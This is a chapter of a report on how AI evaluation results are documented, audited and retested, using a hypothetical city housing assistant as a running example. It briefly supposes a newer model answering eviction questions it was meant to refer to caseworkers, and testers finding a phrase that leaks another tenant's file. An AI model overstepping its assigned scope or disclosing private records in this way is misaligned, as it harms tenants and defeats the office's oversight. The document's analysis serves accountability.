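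NIST's position is reasonable because a premature standard could entrench poor practices for years. But a document that followed every recommendation for the housing assistant's model would omit the search index, the standing instructions and the filter. The office doesn't have to wait for NIST, because the draft lets anyone add main fields through a profile. Adding fields for the date of the index, the standing instructions and the filter settings would fill the worst gaps.

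Organisations could also build on the sample card for a deployed product in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026). Ordinary model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model, don't have to disclose the prompts used in testing. The proposed card would require the prompts, scoring method, marking thresholds and evaluation dates. But the sample is invented, which tends to support NIST's view that the practice is immature.

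### The EU's technical documentation

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the whole system before selling it. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. For testing, this includes the procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why the metrics suit the system and describe the system's limitations, including its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for.

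This is close to a good internal record. The provider must keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but the Act doesn't give the public or the deployer a right to see it. If the housing assistant decides eligibility, the office will receive the instructions for use, which include the declared accuracy, but the vendor will keep the signed test reports, so the office should ask for them in the contract. The duty doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

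General-purpose models have a separate list, Annex XI. Article 53 requires their developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, but the annex gives little detail on testing unless the model has systemic risk. For those models, developers must describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and results, how they looked for limitations, and any adversarial testing. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from Annex XI unless the model has systemic risk.

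A vendor that builds on somebody else's model gets even less information. The developer must tell it enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list of what to provide, in Annex XII, doesn't include test results. The housing vendor may therefore have to rely on the same published card as everyone else.

### The STREAM standard

These documents give little detail on what to report for a single test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give that detail in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, but only for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, settled on 28 criteria, and provide a three-page template for developers to fill in.

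The criteria cover the threat, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. For example, a report must at least give the number of questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the original number of questions and how the developer chose the subset. Everything must be in one document, so that readers don't have to search other papers for the human scores.

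STREAM also asks developers to explain which scores would change their minds. In one of the sample texts, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. Novices score 60% on the test, and giving real laboratory help is probably harder than picking an answer, so a model that scores lower than they do is unlikely to be dangerous in this way. A score of 60% or more would only mean that the developer needs to test further.

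The standard rates the reporting, not the test, so a report can meet every criterion even if the test it describes was very poor. Readers would at least have enough information to recognise that.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because few others available were as detailed. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what findings would disprove its conclusions.

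One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct option per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct options, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Although this recommendation came after OpenAI's report, OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

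Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Readers of the original chart could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

| | What it documents | Who can read it | Must it include test results? |
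|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | Datasets and models | The public | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | High-risk systems | Authorities | Yes, with signed reports |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | General-purpose models | Authorities | Yes, but the annex gives details only for models with systemic risk |
| STREAM | Single tests of chemical and biological risk | The public | Yes, for developers that choose to follow it |

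### Evaluation Cards

People have to apply STREAM by reading each report, and newer models have long since replaced the three that Reed and colleagues looked at. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) automates the checking. Its system gathers results from leaderboards, testing software and other public sources into one database and shows, beside each score, what is missing.

To decide what a complete report should contain, one study screened 748 papers, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations. It also drew on interviews with evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy. It then applied the result to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper reports two of its own figures inconsistently, with 10 interviews and 101,843 test results in the abstract but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in the main text.

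The system traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, someone might write that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The full path shows that this figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis. Comparing it with a score on the original benchmark would mean comparing results on different sets of questions.

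Each record then shows whether somebody else could rerun the test, how much of the expected documentation exists, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree. If the scores disagree, it also shows whether their settings differed. Researchers can see the missing settings by name, while other readers get a plain sentence, such as "Nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model." The cards don't give grades, because Reuel and colleagues want to expose omissions without enforcing a standard.

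About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length is missing from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. A low length limit can cut answers short. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a score. The developers' entries for these pairs included none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

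Some of these gaps may be settings that developers reported but the software collecting the scores missed. For example, if a developer states the temperature on page 80 of a PDF and the software doesn't pick it up, the setting counts as missing. Readers would also struggle to find a setting reported that deep in a document.

The figure for documentation needs more caution because it probably underestimates what benchmark makers have written. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected information, equivalent to three of 28 fields. Much of that information comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had a match for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no description there, whatever its makers had published. The 10.7% is still a fair measure of what a user of the database can see.

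For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so almost nobody could have noticed a mistake. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold does not account for chance, and on a 30-question test two extra correct answers add almost seven percentage points. Even so, a buyer who sees a single published score should consider that another tester might get a noticeably different one.

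### What model and system cards leave out

Developers of large models often publish a longer document called a system card or model report. Despite the name, many system cards describe tests of the model and contain little about the products that other companies build on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded public information about 30 widely used AI agents. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer could easily assume that the model developer's safety tests cover the agent.

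Smaller developers' model cards have plenty of technical detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and over 90% of them covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in depth.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content. These disclaimers don't explain how anyone tested for this, which failures occurred or what kind of attack caused them. Safety coverage depends more on which company wrote the card than on the model's popularity, so a buyer can't assume that a widely used model has a thorough card. Many cards also don't disclose that the developer trained the model on another model's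 output. If the housing assistant refuses questions about evictions, the vendor may be unable to find out whether such training is the cause.

### Reasons for withholding results

Developers give three main reasons for leaving details out of test reports: the details could help people misuse the model, reveal trade secrets, or contaminate future tests. Each reason is sometimes valid, but none explains the most common omissions, such as the temperature setting or the number of questions in a test, which would be of almost no use to a competitor or to someone trying to misuse the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that journals reject papers that don't state the model's version, its capability tier and whether its reasoning mode was on, and estimates that including these details would take about two sentences.

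The strongest reason to withhold details of a test is that someone could misuse them. If testers found a phrase that makes the housing assistant reveal another tenant's file, the office shouldn't publish the phrase before the vendor has fixed the fault, but it can still report that 4 of 200 attempts succeeded. For weapons tests, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report. Readers then have to trust the body, but no longer depend on the developer alone. A sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out can also show how hard a test is.

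Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside, because only the company knows what the secret is worth. BSA (2025), a software industry group, asked NIST for tiers of transparency and for protection of proprietary information. Tiers are sensible, since a customer under a confidentiality agreement can see more than the public can. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a case where such protection goes too far. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported outside evaluators' editorial independence, but around the same time, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another person told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. When it does, a company that alone decides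 what to remove can also remove unfavourable findings.

Contamination justifies keeping most of a test private, but not all of it. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example question gives readers a good idea of a private test while keeping nearly all of it secret. The housing office has even less reason to keep its questions private, because they have already passed through the vendor's system and it will write new ones for any retest. It could publish all 1,000 once it has removed personal details. Removing them may be too much work, because an unusual household can be recognisable even without a name.

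Withholding details of a test also wastes other people's time. Marking the launch test took the housing office about 67 hours. If nine other cities are considering the same assistant and can't tell from the report what the office tested, each may have to repeat the work, which would take about 600 hours in total. The office could write a usable report in perhaps a day.

### One result, reported twice

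Suppose the office runs its launch test in February. To pass, the system must answer at least 462 of 500 random enquiries correctly and give at most one harmful answer to 500 high-stakes questions. The vendor puts a summary on its website and the office publishes its own report, both based on the same data.

| | Vendor's website | Office's report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "97% correct in a city's independent test" | 467 of 500 random enquiries correct, or 93.4% ± 2.2 points. Passed |
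| Harmful answers | "99.4% safe" | 3 in 500 high-stakes questions. Near miss. The true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 45 households a year |
| Comparison | "Beats the phone line's 90%" | Phone line 90%, from recordings of last year's calls |
| Referrals to a caseworker | Not mentioned | 18 of the random enquiries, all counted as wrong; 90 of the high-stakes questions, within the limit of 100 |
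| System | The product's name | Version 3.2 through the public chat window, filters on, search index of 10 February |
| Marking | "Checked by experienced caseworkers" | Two caseworkers marked every answer and disagreed on 31 of 1,000; a third decided. None had worked on the assistant |
| Harmful failures | Not mentioned | Two outdated appeal deadlines; one tenant wrongly told that a lodger's rent doesn't count as income |
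| Changes to the plan | Not mentioned | The vendor updated the index on day three. The office repeated the 140 questions it had already sent; four marks changed, two in each direction |
| Not tested | Not mentioned | Follow-up questions, languages other than English, repeated runs, whether residents understand the answers |
| Decision | "Ready for residents" | Everyday questions only, and only after a further test shows that the assistant passes high-stakes questions to caseworkers |

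The vendor hasn't invented any of its figures. It got 97% by leaving out the 18 referrals and counting 467 correct answers out of the remaining 482. But the phone line's 90% includes every call, so the two percentages were calculated differently. The 99.4% is also arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that the assistant missed the pass mark for harmful answers. "Independent" is an overstatement too, because the office had spent a year choosing this vendor.

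The office's report contains the figures a reader would need to argue with it. A tenants' group might object that 45 households is too many, or that testing only in English leaves out the residents who most need help. The vendor might argue that a referral isn't a wrong answer. The report would be better still with two sample questions, one typical and one that the assistant got wrong.

The office can discourage the website version with a contract clause that lets the vendor quote the result only with both pass marks, the outcome for each, and a link to the full report.

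## Outside assessors and testing again after release

Readers of the office's full report can check its arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether the office was lenient with a vendor it had spent a year choosing. An outside assessor, who neither built nor bought the assistant, can re-mark a sample of the answers. The assessor can also question choices that the office and the vendor no longer notice, such as a definition of "harmful" that leaves out late payments.

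To do this well, the assessor needs to be independent of whoever pays, able to examine the system and its records, competent, and free to publish. An honest expert who sees only the vendor's slides can do little more than check the vendor's calculations. If the expert sees everything but needs the vendor's permission to publish, residents will probably read only the favourable reports.

### Independent verification organisations

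An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that American lawmakers mostly want IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risks, and argues that IVOs should also assess ordinary products where people use them. The need for outside assessment depends on how a model is used. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening warrants an outside assessment.

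Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate paying for an assessment from choosing the assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could try another agency. Under their proposal, AI companies would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and the fund's administrator would choose the assessor and pay for completed work whatever the result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials.

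Before testing, the assessor would record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the evidence never arrived, the assessor could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. The company and the IVOs' overseer would get the full report. A buyer would get the findings relevant to its own use, and the public would get a statement of the scope, the result and the limitations.

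In one of their examples, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. The housing office could have the same problem if only the vendor holds the logs. Its contract should require the vendor to give data directly to an assessor.

Kalkar and colleagues argue from precedents and have no data on how well IVOs work. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain from compulsory assessments. Most of the bodies in their scheme don't exist yet, and it seems unlikely that anyone would set up a fund administrator and an arbitrator for one city's chatbot. But a city can copy the cheaper parts. Its auditor, rather than the office or the vendor, can choose the assessor, and the contract can guarantee payment and publication whatever the result.

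### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed an assessment framework and tried it on two real systems. They use "assurance" to mean an evaluation of both how an organisation built a system and what the system produces. The framework has a chart of who is responsible at each stage, interview questions for each role, a rubric that grades both process and outcomes from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template. The lowest overall grade means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

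The researchers interviewed four employees about a large company's tool for tagging business documents, and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked what they thought of it.

The interviews revealed problems that no accuracy test would have found. The company's managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool in testing, and it was never put into use. At the housing agency, a user of the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some interviewees struggled to remember early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation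 with little money should bring in an assessor early, while staff remember why they made their decisions and changes are cheap.

This is good evidence that an outsider with the right questions can find problems, but it hardly tests the rest of the framework. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation, so they tried out only the half of the framework that deals with process. They applied their own rubric, which they had based partly on interviews about the first system. They didn't interview anyone who needed housing. Nobody has yet shown that an assessment of this kind improves a system. The accounting firm PwC, which has shown interest in becoming an accredited AI tester in Singapore, sponsors a centre that helped fund the study.

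Companies may not want such assessments. One of the six experts, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. If that is typical, companies will submit to it only when a law or a large customer requires it.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Each developer must hire an auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

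Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify the redactions, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

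The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own published safety framework, and how good its internal controls are. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so a company could pass an audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The developer also chooses the auditor, and a firm that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

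Other states have gone less far. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law from September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official IVO status but does not require developers to hire an IVO. Connecticut has a pilot in which up to five approved IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore began with finished products, so its experience is more useful to a housing office. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, launched a pilot to collect good practice in testing. Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from a different organisation than the one that built or deployed it. Testers had to test the application as well as the model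 inside it.

The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for people outside the organisation. According to the AI Verify Foundation, deciding what to test took considerable effort, and the testers mostly used test data specific to the application, often with red teaming or simulated edge cases. It reports that they rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. Human reviewers and language models did most of the marking, and participants warned that the models need careful calibration against human reviewers.

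The foundation also recommends checking the steps inside an application. In the housing assistant, a tester would first check whether the search found the right rule, then mark the answer. A better model won't fix the problem if the search found last year's rule.

The pilot shows what competent testers do with a real product. Because the foundation set out to collect methods, the pilot doesn't show how often such products fail or whether outside testing made these 17 safer.

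The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that a permanent scheme followed in July 2025. By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One application was a hospital chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and doses. Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to recognise good testers, and in May 2026 the government announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, due to open in the third quarter of the year.

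### Conflicts, missing standards and secrecy

A compulsory fund would stop companies from choosing a lenient assessor, but it wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies, and that the two groups often share views about risk. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. This could give evaluators far better information than they usually get, but the companies still control the terms of access.

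Advising the organisation is another source of conflicts of interest. Two of the experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted assessors to form a continuing partnership with the organisation and help it improve. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling such help to the companies they evaluate. This restriction makes sense, because an assessor paid to repair the housing assistant would later have to judge its own repairs. The assessor can still list the faults it found and recommend changes, as long as someone else makes them.

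The shortage of standards is harder to address. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same assistant because one counts referrals as errors and the other doesn't. A buyer also has no reliable way to tell a good assessor from a bad one. Several bodies are working on parts of the problem. In August 2026 CREST, which accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard for firms that test the security of AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). A British group is drawing up a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics for assessors (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*).

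Kalkar and colleagues reply that governments can start by approving assessors for narrow kinds of work and add requirements as methods improve. They also suggest including simulated cases in evaluators' ordinary work, an idea from proficiency testing in forensic laboratories. The housing office could already do this by hiding 20 answers with known errors among the 200 it sends to an assessor and counting how many the assessor catches.

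Separate versions of a report can protect a company's trade secrets, but the public version should always give the result and list what the assessor wasn't allowed to see.

### Why results expire

Even an excellent assessment covers only the version and use that the assessor examined. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that changes after an assessment are not covered. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at the leading labs at about two months, so a lab that passes an annual audit in January could release five more models before the next audit.

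Small changes can do as much damage as a new model or new rent limits, so they are also a reason to test again. If the vendor tells the assistant to keep its answers short, the assistant may leave out the appeal deadline. The users can change too, for example when a charity begins sending people with eviction notices to a service that the office tested on everyday questions.

Organisations therefore have to keep measuring after release, and few of them are sure how. In Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST staff summarise 87 papers and three workshops, which brought together about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds:

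- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available
- human factors: whether people find the system clear and its output good
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the rules that apply to it
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects on people are good

Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and struggled to keep up with vendors' releases. Many also couldn't see inside the products they had bought. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the literature, which suggests researchers have neglected a problem practitioners run into. Rao and colleagues reported opinions and published work but didn't test any monitoring method, so a housing office won't learn from them how many conversations to read each week.

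### Changes in European and American rules

The EU AI Act requires post-market monitoring of high-risk systems. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The deployer must monitor how the system works and tell the provider about problems. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died. For an assistant that decides eligibility, these duties start in December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules.

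The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. The term also covers a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. New rent limits are easy to plan for, but a new underlying model may count as a substantial modification, depending on what the vendor's original assessment covers. Since most vendors in this field assess themselves, the vendor will usually be the first to decide whether a change counts. An office that starts using an information-only assistant to decide claims could itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

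Illinois also requires developers to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" frontier model, but developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description.

The FDA's method for medical devices is stricter because the agency, an outsider, first reviews the manufacturer's plan for changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a plan describing the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The agency reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. For example, the maker of a scan-reading program could retrain it on new images if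 the retrained program met the plan's accuracy limits.

This arrangement works only for foreseeable changes, and a vague plan would in effect permit any change. But it settles arguments about testing before anyone is in a hurry to release an update.

### A change plan for the housing assistant

The office can write a similar plan into its contract. The vendor would have to announce every change to the model, instructions, search tool or filters, and the two sides would agree in advance on the test for each.

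| What changes | Test before residents get it | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Regression set on the old and new versions, then the full launch test with new questions | Keep the old model, which the vendor must leave available for 60 days after the switch |
| Instructions, search tool or filters | Regression set; a caseworker reads every answer that got worse | Undo the change |
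| Benefit rules | New answer key, every question on the changed rule, and the regression set | Refer questions about that rule to caseworkers |
| Users, such as a new language or a new group | New questions from those users, and a scripted field test with some of them | Keep that group on the existing service |
| Nothing, according to the vendor | Regression set once a month and a weekly sample of live answers | Ask the vendor what changed; repeat the launch test if it can't explain |

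A regression set is a fixed list of questions that testers run after every change to find answers that used to be right and are now wrong. The office could use 300 questions, with an automated grader for the routine runs. Because the vendor's system sees the same questions each time, the score will gradually become a poor estimate of accuracy, but testers can still use the set to find what an update broke.

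Each week, a caseworker marks a random sample of 100 live answers, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. If accuracy drops from 93% to 88%, one week's sample will give about 88% ± 6 points, so the apparent drop could be due to chance. Combining four weeks' samples narrows the margin to ± 3 points, which is enough to show a real decline. The office should remove names before marking, since some workshop participants in the NIST study worried that monitoring would invade users' privacy.

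A random sample will miss most rare errors, so caseworkers should also read conversations that led to a complaint or a phone call. They should count these separately, because conversations chosen this way are worse than average.

Each harmful answer should also become a test question. Suppose the assistant gives a tenant the wrong deadline for sending in a document. After someone has phoned the tenant, the office saves the conversation and the system version, and works out with the vendor whether the search, the instructions or the model caused the error. A caseworker then writes four differently worded versions of the question, without personal details, and a colleague checks the answer key. The office gives the vendor one version to help with the repair and keeps the other three to test whether the repair also works for wordings the vendor hasn't seen. These questions make the regression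 set harder over time, so the office should report the score on them separately from the score on the original 300.

### When the vendor changes the model

Suppose the model's developer announces that it will retire the model in three months, and the vendor proposes a newer one. The office has to run the regression set on both versions while the old one is still available. The old version gets 281 of 300 questions right and the new one 286, so the vendor calls the change an upgrade.

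The new version corrected 19 answers but got 14 wrong that the old version had got right, which the total doesn't show. When the office ran the old version twice, only five answers went from right to wrong, so chance probably doesn't explain all 14. Nine of the 14 were about lodgers, and the transcripts show that the new version no longer asked whether the lodger paid rent. After the vendor added an instruction, the nine answers were right again.

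That repair was fitted to the regression set, so the office now needs to run the full launch test with new questions. It should also have caseworkers re-mark a sample of the automated grader's decisions, because a grader that worked well on the old model's short answers may score longer ones too high. It must also recheck that the assistant passes high-stakes questions to caseworkers. A more capable model may be more likely to answer an eviction question itself, although the office launched the assistant for everyday questions only.

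Marking a launch test takes about 67 hours. If the vendor adopted every release from a leading lab, the office would spend about 400 hours a year on marking. The office could limit the vendor to two planned model changes a year, with exceptions for security fixes and retired models, or share the marking with other cities. An outside assessor should look at each new model, but needn't return for every change to the instructions.

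### When the benefit rules change

If the city raises its rent limit for a couple from €800 to €850 on 1 April, both the assistant and the test will be out of date, even though the model hasn't changed. Until someone corrects the answer key, the test will mark €800 as right and €850 as wrong. The office should label every test question with the rules it depends on, so that a caseworker can find the 80 or so affected questions in minutes.

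The vendor loads the new limits into a test copy of the assistant in March. The office then tests it with dates on either side of the change. A couple paying €830 is over the limit for March but within it for April, and a resident who asks in April about a March claim needs the old figure. Deleting the old rule from the search index would therefore cause errors, while leaving it there without dates could lead the assistant to mix the old and new rules. The other 220 regression questions should get the same answers as before. If any of those answers change, the update affected more than the rent limits.

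Residents will also ask different questions in April, such as why a payment has gone up, or why a neighbour's has gone up when theirs hasn't. Last year's enquiries may include few of these. The office can double its weekly sample to 200 answers for the first month and add the new kinds of question to its next launch test. Until it has a new score, it should also say on its website that the February score is from a test under the old rules.
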